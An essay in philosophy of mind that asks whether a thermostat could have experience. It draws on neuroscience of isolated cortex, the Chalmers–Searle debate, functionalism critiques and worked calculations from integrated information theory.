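Colombo and colleagues examined EEG recordings from ten children, made while they were awake, before surgery and between 6 and 36 months after it. The surgery disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region towards the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers measured how steeply signal strength falls from low to high frequencies, which tracks the level of consciousness in sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. After surgery, the fall became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. In nine, it was outside the range for a comparison group of 44 children when awake, and the average steepness was between the averages for the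 two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Activity in the cortex on the other side still resembled wakefulness.

The surgery also helps to show what keeps the cortex awake. When surgeons disconnect a hemisphere, both hemispheres lose their connections with each other, but only the disconnected one loses its connections with the thalamus and brainstem, deeper in the brain. Colombo and colleagues conclude that the loss of these deeper connections is the main cause of the slow waves. This would fit the argument in *When does consciousness arise?* that consciousness depends on feelings produced in the upper brainstem and not on the cortex. If that is right, the structures that matter may be simpler than the cortex, though still far more complex than a thermostat.

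Colombo and colleagues describe their findings as provisional support for absent or reduced awareness. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite prominent slow waves, and scalp electrodes may miss small areas of more wakeful activity. The researchers suggest also testing isolated cortex with magnetic pulses.

### Conscious for whom?

A defender of conscious thermostats can accept all these findings, because they show only which structures contribute to the experience of someone who can report it. As with the anaesthetised patients discussed earlier, people can report only their own experiences. The cerebellum might have experiences of its own that the person doesn't share, and a few neurons in a dish might have experiences too.

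The isolated hemisphere is a real example of this problem. Colombo and colleagues take seriously the possibility that it has a consciousness separate from the child's, but they could not test this by asking the child, who would give the same answers either way. They had to use a measure that other researchers had checked against people's reports. That is reasonable for a hemisphere, which closely resembles the one that supports the child's waking experience, but applying such measures to simpler circuits is more doubtful. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) describes versions of the complexity index for slices of cortex and cell cultures, but cautions that these versions cannot be used to infer consciousness directly.

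If a missing experience can always belong to someone else, no result could ever show that anything lacks experience. This is a real weakness of the objection, but it does not make hidden experiences unlikely. It only means that research on brains cannot tell us whether they exist, which is what the objector said.

The problem is also worse for a cerebellum or a thermostat, which will never give a report, than for a dreamer or an unresponsive patient. We can wake the dreamer, and the patient may recover, so we can check a measure's predictions against what they later say.

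The objection also weakens the case for conscious thermostats. Chalmers's evidence for his double-aspect principle comes largely from what people say about their experiences. If such evidence has no bearing on systems that cannot report, it gives us no reason to extend the principle to them either. Chalmers can accept this because he claims only that the question is open, but someone who believes that thermostats are conscious would need other evidence.

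A better reply is that if a single property explains all the known contrasts, it is reasonable to suspect that experience depends on that property everywhere. In each case, experience seems to go with neurons that can affect one another in widespread and varied ways. Neurons in the cortex can do this when someone is awake, dreaming or under ketamine, but much less in dreamless sleep or under propofol, and the cerebellum's wiring seems poorly suited to it. Scientists often generalise from known cases in this way, but the example of barbiturates showed that such conclusions can be wrong.

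Another possible explanation of the same contrasts is that these interactions join many small experiences into the single experience of a person, rather than producing experience. When the cortex falls into slow waves, the person's experience would break up into pieces that nobody could report. Both explanations predict the same reports, so the evidence about brains does not directly favour either.

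But the evidence makes the second explanation less attractive. It needs a condition for when small experiences join, so, like Tye's panpsychism, it still has to draw a line. The first explanation also needs a line, but it doesn't need the extra experiences. For someone with no prior opinion, this is a modest reason to extend the findings about brains to other things.

### What this would mean for a thermostat

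If the findings generalise, a thermostat does very badly. Suppose someone pushes the bimetallic strip against its contact and records the response in a table, as researchers do for the cortex. The table would need only two rows, one for the contact and one for the heater. Both would change from 0 to 1, then back to 0 once the room had warmed up. The response might last several minutes, but it would have almost no variety.

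A thermostat has feedback, because the heater it controls warms its metal strip. But this feedback opposes the change that started it, so it is more like inhibition in the cerebellum than mutual excitation in the cortex. If the cerebellum's tens of billions of neurons cannot support experience because they interact in the wrong way, a metal strip that opens and closes one contact is much less likely to support it.

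This does not show that the thermostat has no experience at all. People stop reporting experience below the cut-off of 0.31, but nobody knows what such a score would mean in a piece of metal. Perhaps experience fades gradually as the interactions become simpler and never disappears. To rule out thermostats, Searle would need evidence of a minimum below which there is no experience, and people's reports can show only where their own experience stops.

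## What a theory of the required structure must supply

When Chalmers and Searle debated in 1997, Chalmers asked why the brain causes consciousness, which of its properties enable it to do so, and what the relevant laws are. Anyone who wants to repair Searle's claim about structure has to answer at least the last two questions. To settle the matter for thermostats, a theory would have to supply:

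1. a property that we can describe without mentioning consciousness
2. a law connecting that property with experience, with both sufficient and necessary conditions
3. a reason to think the property is intrinsic, not observer-relative
4. the right level of detail for describing it
5. a threshold, or a scale that extends down to the simplest systems
6. a rule for what counts as one system
7. evidence that could count against the theory

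### A property and a law

The phrase "the causal powers to produce consciousness" explicitly mentions consciousness. The same fault can be harder to notice in a word like "perceives". Suppose someone proposes that everything that perceives its surroundings is conscious. If perceiving includes experiencing, we would have to know whether a thermostat is conscious before we could apply the theory to it. If it doesn't, the strip's response to cold air might count as perceiving, and the theory would then imply that the thermostat is conscious.

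Philosophers can remove mental words from a theory by replacing them with letters. Ned Block's 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates this with a toy theory of pain, in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and an "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. If X replaces pain and Y replaces worry, then skin damage causes X, X causes Y and an "ouch", and Y causes a wrinkled brow. According to the theory, anything in state X is in pain. This is a simple form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects. The toy theory may be a poor theory of pain, but we can check whether a machine fits it.

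The theory must also include a law connecting the property with experience. Digestion needs no such law, because someone who knew everything about the particles in a stomach could work out that it was digesting. Chalmers argues that experience is different, since there is no contradiction in a world physically identical to ours but without experience. Searle grants this, but adds that such a world would have different laws of nature, because in ours biology causes consciousness. They disagree about whether the law counts as physical, but the theory needs it either way. We know how a thermostat's strip bends and closes a circuit, and learning more about metals would not tell us whether the thermostat feels anything.

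If the law gives only sufficient conditions, it can show that some systems are conscious but cannot exclude any. To exclude thermostats, we need a condition that every conscious thing must meet. The neuroscientist Romain Brette suggests one in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*. In the television series *Bewitched*, Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes until she twitches it again. Brette thinks they plainly experience nothing while frozen, and concludes that experience requires change, so something fixed in one state, such as "cold", cannot have any. This is plausible, but it excludes less than it seems to, because the atoms in a thermostat's strip never stop moving, and on a winter's day the contact opens and closes many times.

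### Programs in rocks and walls

Searle objects that functional organisation and information are observer-relative. If he is right, they cannot explain experience, which is intrinsic.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, supports this with the example of the wall behind him. A program can run on almost any material, as long as someone can treat the material's states as 0s and 1s. He argues that the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program. On this view, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running every program, including any that the brain runs.

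*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out and criticises a more detailed argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1988. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. A rock watched for seven minutes is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings constantly affect it. If we label all its physical states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. Similar labels would make the rock match any other finite-state automaton that takes no input.

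Chalmers replies that the rules must also hold for states the system could have been in but wasn't. Imagine a thermostat that can heat, cool or stay idle, and that always pauses between heating and cooling. It checks the room every minute, and this table gives its next state:

| Current state | Room too cold | Room OK | Room too hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Heating | Idle | Idle |
| Idle | Heating | Idle | Cooling |
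| Cooling | Idle | Idle | Cooling |

Suppose that over seven minutes the thermostat goes through heating, heating, idle, idle, cooling, cooling, idle. We can make a rock in the same room match this by calling its physical states in the first two minutes "heating", those in the fifth and sixth "cooling", and the others "idle". But the run used only six of the nine rules. If someone had opened a window in the fourth minute and let in cold air, the idle thermostat would have started heating. The rock would have cooled slightly and entered a physical state with no label, rather than returning to one of the states we called "heating". So the rock matches what the thermostat did in those seven minutes without having its organisation.

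More complex automata are much harder to implement. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, considers one with 1,000 parts that can each take ten values. It has at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, and to implement it, a wall would have to satisfy them all reliably. Hardly any physical systems would do so, although every physical system implements some very simple automaton.

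Chalmers also rescued part of Putnam's argument. Suppose a system has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it and a record of every input it receives. Each possible history leaves the system in a different physical state, and we can label that state with whatever state a given automaton would have reached. The system then follows all of the automaton's rules. A thermostat with a dial and a complete log of its readings would therefore implement every automaton that switched the heating and cooling at the same times, including one that did enormous calculations in between. Chalmers admits that this is counterintuitive.

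He solves this by dividing the system's state into parts, each in its own region of space, and requiring the parts to affect one another as the automaton's parts do. The labelling trick then works only if each part keeps a record of all the others. A system with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers thinks his definition should exclude even these impossibly large systems, but leaves open how.

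Another difficulty is that possibilities that never occur may seem irrelevant to experience. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a program. Chalmers can accept this, because he thinks the sequence isn't enough. But suppose someone cuts the wire to the cooler on a winter day when the room never gets too hot. The thermostat no longer matches its table, although everything else that happens that day is the same. If its experience depended on matching the table, cutting an unused wire could change the experience or end it.

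Chalmers mentions a similar problem, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised in 1989, and says it needs a fuller treatment than he gives it. It is a serious problem for Chalmers's view, because if only the actual sequence matters, Putnam's rock qualifies again, and if unused possibilities matter, the wire matters too. But the problem doesn't show that organisation is observer-relative, because whether the wire is connected doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

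Searle did not rely entirely on the argument about walls, because he thought a better definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every wall runs every program. Preston distinguishes that argument from Searle's more basic claim that symbols are observer-relative. Searle allows that we might discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched a text-editing program. He compares this to finding natural objects shaped like chairs, which would not function as chairs until somebody used them that way.

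This concession gives Chalmers most of what he needs. A bridging law could refer to the pattern of causes and effects without mentioning computation. Searle wrote in 1990 that people define thermostats, unlike computers, by their physical effects, and that this is why nobody talks of making carburettors out of pigeons. To reconcile this with his 1997 claim that thermostats are observer-relative, he would have to say that only the name depends on people. His objection would then not apply to a law about the effects.

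His better objection is that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material it occurs in. A word processor imitates a typewriter, but nobody thinks the program explains how typewriters work. If the same is true of brains, organisation could be objective and still not be what produces experience. Chalmers agrees that more is needed. He calls his account of implementation the easy half of the work, and the harder half is showing that minds arise because of organisation.

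Information is more clearly observer-relative when it means information about something. Brette points out that someone could replace a thermostat's temperature sensor with a random number generator without changing how the rest of the device works. Only an outside observer can connect the thermostat's states with temperature, so he concludes that it cannot be conscious of temperature. But it could still have some experience. A reader of his post replied that injecting current into the visual cortex makes a person see a flash even when there is no light. Chalmers's proposal requires only differences that have effects, and a thermostat has those whatever they are about.

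### Too liberal or too chauvinist

Even if organisation is objective, a theorist still has to decide how much of it to include. Block describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, it gives a Coke for a dime, while a nickel only moves it to its second state. In its second state, it gives a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and either coin returns it to its first state. No functionalist would say that this machine wants a dime in its first state and a nickel in its second, but the simplest functionalist theories say much the same about people, on the basis of a far longer table of states, inputs and outputs.

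Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. He argues that every form of functionalism has at least one of these faults. Someone could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that fits the toy theory of pain but feels nothing. A theory based on a complete table of a person's psychology might still be too liberal. Block imagines a robot with little men in its head who watch lights and press buttons, each carrying out one entry in the table. Functionalists could exclude such cases by tying the theory more closely to human psychology, but they would then also exclude creatures whose minds work differently from ours.

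The same problem arises for inputs and outputs. If they have to be light on a retina and movements of arms and legs, a creature with other senses and no limbs has no mind, but if they can be anything at all, a country's economy might have one.

Someone who thinks thermostats might be conscious could fairly object that Block assumes his machine feels nothing. We cannot call a theory too liberal without already knowing which things lack minds. But the objection doesn't affect his more general point that whether a system counts as conscious depends on how detailed the required structure is.

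Someone who feels cold and turns up the heating can be described at three levels of detail. In the least detailed description, cold puts them in a state that leads to more heat. A fuller description adds that this state is available to memory, speech and planning, and the fullest also mentions particular receptors in the skin and cells in the brain. All three are true of the person, but a silicon copy of the person's brain would fit only the first two, and a thermostat fits only the first.

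Research on people can help a little. When the air cools slightly, blood vessels in the skin often narrow without the person feeling cold. So a state can be caused by cold and help keep the body warm without the person feeling anything. But a defender of hidden experiences can explain this evidence away.

Shevlin, in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021), points out that other systems are unlikely to share our architecture exactly, which makes most scientific theories of consciousness hard to apply to them. He calls this the specificity problem. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, illustrates it with global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Stanislas Dehaene, who defends the theory, has written both that consciousness is just brain-wide information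 sharing and that the capacity to report is a key feature of a conscious state. Evidence from people fits both descriptions, but many animals might meet the first, while few besides humans could meet the second.

De Weerd also discusses a dilemma from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. If a theorist lists everything that happens when people are conscious, there is good evidence that the list is sufficient for consciousness, but we can't use it to judge whether a system with only some of those features is conscious. A shorter list applies to more systems, but there is less evidence that it is sufficient. Thermostats are an extreme case, because any list short enough for them to meet omits nearly everything we have learned about the brain.

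De Weerd answers that theorists can state the theory at several levels, rather than choosing one, and use each to adjust the probability that a system is conscious. Suppose, for simplicity, that someone is certain a theory is right in outline. They give a detailed version a probability of 0.60, an intermediate version 0.35 and the least detailed version 0.05. If a thermostat meets only the last, it has a 5 per cent chance of being conscious. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but de Weerd acknowledges that the numbers are hard to choose. The thermostat's probability depends entirely on the 0.05, and evidence from humans is of very little help in setting that figure.

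Chalmers suggests a level of organisation fine enough to determine what causes a system's behaviour. For the brain, he thinks this is probably the level of neurons or higher. But in his argument about replacing neurons with silicon, the brain keeps all its organisation. The argument therefore doesn't show how much organisation a system can lose before experience stops, and a thermostat has almost none of a brain's organisation.

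Perhaps there is no single right level. Birch considers the view that consciousness is a physical property, though we could not work this out from the concept alone. If that is true, he argues, "consciousness" may not refer definitely to any one property, because several properties always occur together in fully conscious people, while some other animals have only some of them. Those animals would then be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. A thermostat could still be definitely unconscious if it lacked all the properties the word might refer to.

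### How much is enough

Many of the properties that might matter for consciousness come in degrees, and a thermostat has several of them to a small degree. It responds to its surroundings, its states carry information, and it is part of a feedback loop. So someone who says that consciousness requires feedback, but not how much, has not yet given a reason to exclude the thermostat. They need either a threshold and a reason for setting it there, or a scale on which even the smallest amount of feedback brings some experience.

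Brette objects to numerical scales of consciousness because dreaming, being awake and being self-conscious differ in kind, not in amount. He may be right about experience, but the property that produces it could still be a quantity. Hydrogen and gold differ in kind, for example, because their atoms have different numbers of protons.

### The strip, the furnace and the room

We also need to know which object the question is about. Donald Walter, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, raised a related point in his 1980 commentary on Searle. Searle argued that if the man following the rules doesn't understand Chinese, it is absurd to suppose that a larger system containing him does. Walter answered that neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace keeps the temperature within limits by itself, but a system containing both can. Similarly, Searle can see even though neither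 of his retinas can.

If experience also belongs to whole systems, finding none in the strip would not rule it out in a larger system that contains the strip. The strip and furnace need a room to heat before they can control the temperature, and the feedback loop passes through the room's air. A theory that requires feedback might therefore exclude the strip but include the strip, furnace and room together. Brette is sceptical that a thermostat is conscious, but he leaves open whether its interaction with the room might produce experience in the combined system.

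It is hard to say where the system ends. If a thermostat's feedback loop can pass through the air, it can also pass through a person who feels chilly and turns up the dial. The system then includes a conscious brain, but few people would conclude that the house is conscious. We need a principle by which the system includes the whole brain when someone sees, but leaves out the house when someone adjusts the heating. Calling the thermostat a single device doesn't give us that principle, because people decided where to put the casing.

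Systems can also overlap. Shagrir points out that a single physical system may implement several complex automata at once, and so might have several minds if the right organisation is enough for a mind. Chalmers accepts a version of this, and would expect two minds in a computer that ran two sufficiently advanced programs at once. Without a rule for counting systems, the strip, the strip and furnace together, and the strip, furnace and room together might each have experiences. Anyone who denies that the thermostat is conscious would have to say which of these systems they mean.

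### Evidence against a theory

A theory that could explain any result would give us no reason to believe what it implies about thermostats. Theorists can predict, for example, which brain injuries will end experience in people, and give up the theory if those predictions are wrong. Tononi and Koch, whom de Weerd quotes, argue that the better their theory does in cases where we are fairly confident about consciousness, the more we can rely on it elsewhere.

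This is reasonable as long as the tests bear on the part of the theory that applies to thermostats. Suppose two theories both connect experience with the same kind of interaction among parts, but one sets a threshold just above the thermostat's level and the other sets no threshold. They could make the same predictions about every brain anyone will ever test, so a long record of success would support both equally and wouldn't help us decide whether thermostats have experience.

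The best evidence would come from people who lose most of the proposed structure and can still tell us what they experience. If someone reported rich experiences from a period when the structure was missing, the structure could not be necessary for experience. But people need a good deal of structure to remember and report anything, so such tests become harder as the proposed structure gets simpler.

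### Finding the structure and explaining consciousness

A theory that met all these requirements would let us identify which systems have experiences, but it might not explain why the structures in those systems come with experience rather than operating without it. Similarly, sailors could predict high tide from the position of the moon long before Newton explained the tides by gravity.

This seems to be why Chalmers says that knowing the required structure would only half-solve the mind-body problem. We would know which properties matter, but not why they bring experience. He thinks there may be no deeper answer, because the bridging laws could be basic, as some laws of physics are. Searle, by contrast, thinks that if we understood in detail how neurons cause consciousness, we would have explained it, just as we explain liquidity by the behaviour of molecules.

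A law stating which structures produce experience might be enough to settle whether thermostats are conscious, even if it didn't explain why those structures produce it. A sailor can use a tide table to tell that a harbour will be too shallow at noon without knowing anything about gravity. But a table for London would mislead someone sailing into Southampton, where the shape of the coast helps to produce a double high tide. A law based only on studies of people might similarly fail for thermostats. If we understood why the structure produces experience, we would have a much better idea of how far the law extends.

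## Integrated information as the required structure

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has worked on a law of this kind for more than twenty years. According to his integrated information theory, a specific physical property, measurable with a formula, is both necessary and sufficient for experience. In principle, the theory therefore implies a definite answer about whether thermostats are conscious.

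Integrated information is a kind of causal power, so the theory is an answer of sorts to the question Chalmers put to Searle. Tononi thinks that whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another, and he agrees with Searle that neither its behaviour nor the program it runs settles the matter. He also specifies exactly what the parts have to do, which Searle does not.

### From axioms to postulates

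Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for it, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for the processes that accompany experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) claim that every conceivable experience has five essential properties. It exists for whoever has it, it is the particular experience it is, it forms a single whole, it includes certain things and no others, and it has a structure. Someone who wakes up in a white bedroom, for example, has a single experience of the room rather than separate experiences of its left and right sides.

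They call these properties axioms and pair each with a postulate, a requirement for physical systems. Because an experience exists for itself, a conscious system must affect itself and not only other things. Because an experience is a single whole, the system must have those effects as a whole, so that dividing it into parts would lose something. Because an experience includes some things and not others, the system must have definite borders.

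### Measuring a whole against its parts

The current formula is the one in version 4.0 of the theory, from 2023, with an amendment that Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) made in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. Without the amendment, the calculation in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of parts and find out, by putting it into each of its possible states in turn, how likely each next state is. Everything outside the set counts as background.
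2. Find the next state that the current state does most to bring about, and the previous state that best accounts for the current one.
3. Cut the set into pieces by replacing connections between them with random noise, and work out how much this weakens the link to each of those states. Keep the smaller of the two losses.
4. Try every possible cut, and choose the one that makes the least difference for the number of connections it severs.
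5. Compare the result with the result for every overlapping set, at every level of detail. Only the set with the highest score is conscious.

For the next state, the loss in step 3 is

*p* × log₂ (*p* ÷ *q*)

where *p* is the probability of that state with the connections intact and *q* is its probability after the cut. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. The final score, small phi (φ), decides whether a system is conscious at all. A longer calculation adds up what the system's various subsets contribute, and the total, big phi (Φ), is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is.

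*Qualia*, a 2009 paper on an earlier version of the theory, uses a digital camera to explain why information alone is not enough for consciousness. A sensor made of a million photodiodes, each either on or off, has two to the power of a million possible states. But each photodiode responds only to the light that falls on it, so the sensor would work the same if it were cut into a million pieces.

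A cut may also block influence in only one direction. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues explain in *System Integrated Information* (2022) that every part of a system must both affect the rest and respond to it. This condition excludes an ordinary thermostat.

### A chain and a loop

We can describe a plain thermostat as two units, a strip and a switch. The air determines the state of the strip, and the strip determines the state of the switch. On a cold day both are on, and both will certainly be on at the next step, so *p* is 1. Now block any influence of the switch on the strip. There wasn't any, so *q* is also 1, and the loss is

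1 × log₂ (1 ÷ 1) = 0

Since the theory uses the cut that makes the least difference, the thermostat scores zero. *PyPhi* (2017), which describes software for these calculations, proves for an earlier version of the theory that a system scores zero unless we can get from every part to every other part by following the connections. The same is true in version 4.0, so a one-way chain would score zero even if it had a million links.

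Now take two units, A and B, each of which copies the other's last state. If both are on, both will be on at the next step. Suppose we replace the connection from A to B with noise. A still copies B and stays on, but B is now on only half the time. The probability that both are on falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is

1 × log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1

This calculation is simplified. The full 2023 rules also require considering a cut to both connections, which loses 2 ibits. The loss per connection is the same, and a tie goes to the larger total, so the full score is 2. By either calculation, two units that only copy each other count as conscious, and a long one-way chain does not.

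In a 2026 amendment, Mayner and colleagues argue that a system with only one possible next state has no alternatives among which to make a difference. They therefore cap the score at −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the next state, so a perfect copying loop now scores zero. If each unit copies correctly only nine times in ten, however, the probability that both do so is 0.81, and a one-way cut reduces it to 0.45. The loss is 0.81 × log₂ (0.81 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.69, and the cap is −log₂ 0.81, or about 0.30. The loop's score is the smaller of the two, 0.30, so the amendment does not rule out a slightly unreliable loop.

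Even a single unit can qualify under the amended formula. If a unit usually keeps its current state but sometimes flips, its score peaks at 0.427, when it keeps its state 74.4 per cent of the time.

This has an odd consequence for McCarthy's thermostat, which leaves the heating as it was while the room is within a degree of the chosen temperature. In that range, its present state determines its next one. If we treat it as a single unit that keeps its state 99 per cent of the time, the cap gives it a score of about 0.0145. In a much colder room, the temperature alone determines the next state, so the score is zero. On this description, the thermostat might have a trace of experience in a comfortable room and none in a cold one. The one-way diagram excluded the thermostat only because the diagram left out the one-degree margin.

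### The photodiode

In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, the 2004 paper that introduced the theory, Tononi imagined a person and a photodiode facing a screen that goes on and off. Both can distinguish light from dark, but presumably only the person sees anything. His explanation was that the photodiode distinguishes between two possibilities, which is one bit of information, whereas the person's brain distinguishes the lit screen from every other experience the person could have had. By 2008, however, he had concluded that the photodiode "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness".

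In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which presents the next version of the theory, Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) withdrew this for ordinary photodiodes. They compare two designs. In one, a detector passes its state to an output and receives no feedback, so they consider the device unconscious. In the other, the detector, D, is connected to a second element, P, which stores whether D was on and feeds this back to D. D also has two light inputs, and turns on only if at least two of its three inputs are on. They calculate a Φ of 1 for this device and call it minimally conscious.

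With one light input on, D turns on only if P is on, so the two elements copy each other, just like A and B. With both light inputs on, D always turns on, and with neither, it always stays off, regardless of P. The feedback makes no difference in either case, so by the theory's own rule the photodiode should have no experience in full light or in darkness, and any experience it does have could hardly be of light.

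Oizumi and colleagues also think that the experience is not about light, because a temperature sensor with the same internal connections would have exactly the same experience. They describe it as roughly "it is like this rather than not like this", which is close to the bare flash that Chalmers imagined for a thermostat. But Chalmers's double-aspect principle, in its unconstrained form, implies that any thermostat has experience, whereas Oizumi and colleagues attribute it only to those with the right internal loop.

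The verdict on the simplest devices has therefore changed repeatedly. In 2008 any photodiode qualified as conscious, in 2014 it needed a loop, and since 2026 the loop must also not be fully predictable. Mayner and colleagues say they amended the formula mainly for a conceptual reason, to make it fit the postulates better. It is hard to put much trust in the current verdict because no experiment on photodiodes or people forced the change.

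### Feedback through the room

A thermostat has a feedback loop, but the loop passes through the surrounding air. A reader of Brette's post on thermostats objected that the 2014 theory would not make a thermostat conscious, because its signals run only one way. Brette replied that this isn't quite true if we count the thermostat's interaction with its surroundings.

When we assess only the strip and the switch, the theory treats the air as background, so feedback through the room does not raise their score. But we can also assess the strip, switch, heater and air together. This larger set forms a loop and might score above zero. To be conscious, it would also have to score higher than every set that overlaps with it, including any clump of molecules in the metal or the air, and nobody knows whether it would.

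This requirement, which the theory calls exclusion, provides a rule for counting systems, which other theories lack. When a person turns up the thermostat, their brain presumably has far more integrated information than the house as a whole, so under the theory the brain is conscious and the house is not.

The calculation is much harder for a real thermostat than for a diagram. The strip pushes on the contact, but the contact also pushes back, so at a fine enough level of detail the influence is not strictly one-way. The theory requires us to consider every level of detail, and according to *Integrated information theory*, the 2026 review by Adam Barrett and colleagues, nobody has done this for any real physical system. The formula also assumes that a system's present state contains everything relevant to what it will do next. This is false for many ordinary descriptions. For instance, we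 can't tell from a room's temperature alone whether the room is warming or cooling. Where the assumption fails, the formula has no single answer. Barrett and colleagues write that this is true of the usual descriptions of brains too.

Even if the thermostat scored zero, that would not mean it contained no experience. Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory divides all matter, without gaps, into conscious patches, most of which have almost no experience. Tononi calls these minimal patches "ontological dust". A thermostat that is not conscious as a whole would consist of such dust or be part of a larger patch. Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the dust proto-conscious and keeping "conscious" for systems with richer experiences. That might make the theory easier to accept, but it would bring back the question of how rich an experience must be to count as conscious.

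### Searle against Koch and Tononi

In a 2013 review of a book by Koch, Searle repeated his objection that information is observer-relative and consciousness is not. Koch and Tononi replied that they agreed with him about consciousness and ordinary information, but that integrated information is different because it consists of differences that a system makes to itself. Searle still held that the information in a photodiode, a smartphone or a proton exists only for someone who knows what the thing does.

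Koch and Tononi's argument is stronger than Searle's. If we replace one connection in the copying loop with noise, the probability that both units will be on falls from 1 to 1/2, whether or not anyone regards them as carrying information. We have to choose which units to describe, but the theory at least has a rule for this, which is to select the set and the level of detail with the highest score. Searle reasonably took "information" to mean messages, but the formula uses only causes and probabilities.

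They also disagreed about panpsychism. Searle had written that consciousness can't be spread over the universe like jam, because there has to be a point where one person's ends and another's begins. Koch and Tononi answered that exclusion provides such points, so you and I each have a consciousness but the United States has no consciousness of its own. This settles where each consciousness ends, but it doesn't address the worry that too many things would be conscious. Searle pointed out that Koch's book had called his view "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and said that the whole cosmos is suffused with sentience.

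In his last objection, which he called the deepest, Searle asked why it should feel like anything to be a system with integrated information, even if Koch and Tononi could define that information without reference to an observer and read it off from the system's physics. Tononi and Boly, in a 2025 overview, hold that the structure of causes and effects accounts for every property of an experience, with no additional ingredients. This would answer Searle's question if true, but it is the claim he wanted them to defend. The formula for integrated information can't establish it, because the formula measures only causes and effects. The case for identifying experience with this structure has to come from the theory's axioms or from evidence about people.

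### Aaronson's grids

Other critics accept the formula for the sake of argument and object to what it implies. In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple expander networks would have more integrated information than a human brain. An expander is a network in which any division into two large pieces cuts many connections, so it tends to have a high Φ. Engineers use expanders for routine tasks such as correcting errors in data.

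Tononi accepted this and, as Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, went further, saying that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. An XOR gate is a switch that turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A grid of a million gates has a thousand rows, so a cut down the middle severs about a thousand connections, and Φ grows roughly in line with the number of rows. With enough gates, the grid could have a higher Φ than any brain.

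Virgil Griffith, who had worked on measures of integrated information, made the theory's panpsychism sound less strange by comparing it to the Kelvin scale. People once found it hard to believe that even the coldest thing they had touched contained a lot of heat. Aaronson replied that he had never objected to panpsychism itself. He could tolerate a theory in which a grid has some consciousness, but not one in which it has vastly more than a person.

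This is a better argument than Searle's dismissal of the photodiode, although both rely on intuition. Someone could accept that a photodiode might be conscious and still be confident that a wall of identical switches does not have a fuller mental life than they do. If they are right, a measure that ranks the wall above a person is not measuring consciousness, however elegant it is, just as a thermometer that reads higher for ice than for steam is not measuring heat.

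Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ need not mean a rich mental life. An inactive grid never changes state, so its experience would never change. The theory also connects grids with the experience of space, so the grid would experience an empty expanse with no passage of time. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, including how much its contents vary, and the grid would score low on most of them.

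The reply makes the result less absurd, but Barrett and colleagues must then give up or reinterpret version 4.0's claim that Φ is the quantity of consciousness. Pautz (2018) asks what an "amount of consciousness" is supposed to be. If Φ does not measure richness, intensity or variety, it is hard to say what a grid has more of than we do.

The 2026 amendment also affects the grids. Perfectly reliable XOR gates leave no alternatives, so a grid of them would score zero. If the gates sometimes failed, the score would rise above zero, although the theory might then count small patches of the grid as conscious instead of the whole. It would be strange if a grid of switches could experience empty space only because its gates occasionally failed.

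### A looped system and its one-way twin

Oizumi and colleagues also showed that two systems can behave alike even though only one is conscious according to the theory. One of their networks has loops and a Φ of 0.76. They built a second network that has no loops and a Φ of zero, but gives the same outputs for at least four steps, whatever the inputs. Where the first network feeds a signal back, the second passes it down a chain of extra elements that store earlier states.

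*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) starts with a looped system that has eight possible states and relabels them to produce a one-way system that goes through the same sequence. The two systems have the same overall pattern of states and differ only in how those states divide into the states of their parts. Chalmers also made organisation depend on a system's parts, so that rocks would not count as running every program. But he would not expect a system to lose its experience when its loops are removed if everything at the right level of organisation stayed the same.

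In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three colleagues used the possibility of such twins to object to the theory, in what they called the unfolding argument. Researchers test theories of consciousness against what people say and do. For any looped system, an unfolded one could say and do the same things. Nothing a system says or does could therefore show that the loops matter, so the theory is either false or outside science.

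Defenders can reply that researchers test the theory on ordinary brains, which have loops, and not on unfolded ones. They study how experience changes as the interactions within these brains change. If integrated information predicted these changes better than anything else, that would be evidence for the theory, even though we can imagine a machine that gives the same reports without integrated information. The unfolding argument also seems to prove too much, because it raises the same difficulty for any theory on which inner workings matter. Searle, for example, thinks that experience depends on neurobiology, but a machine without neurons could imitate the reports just as well.

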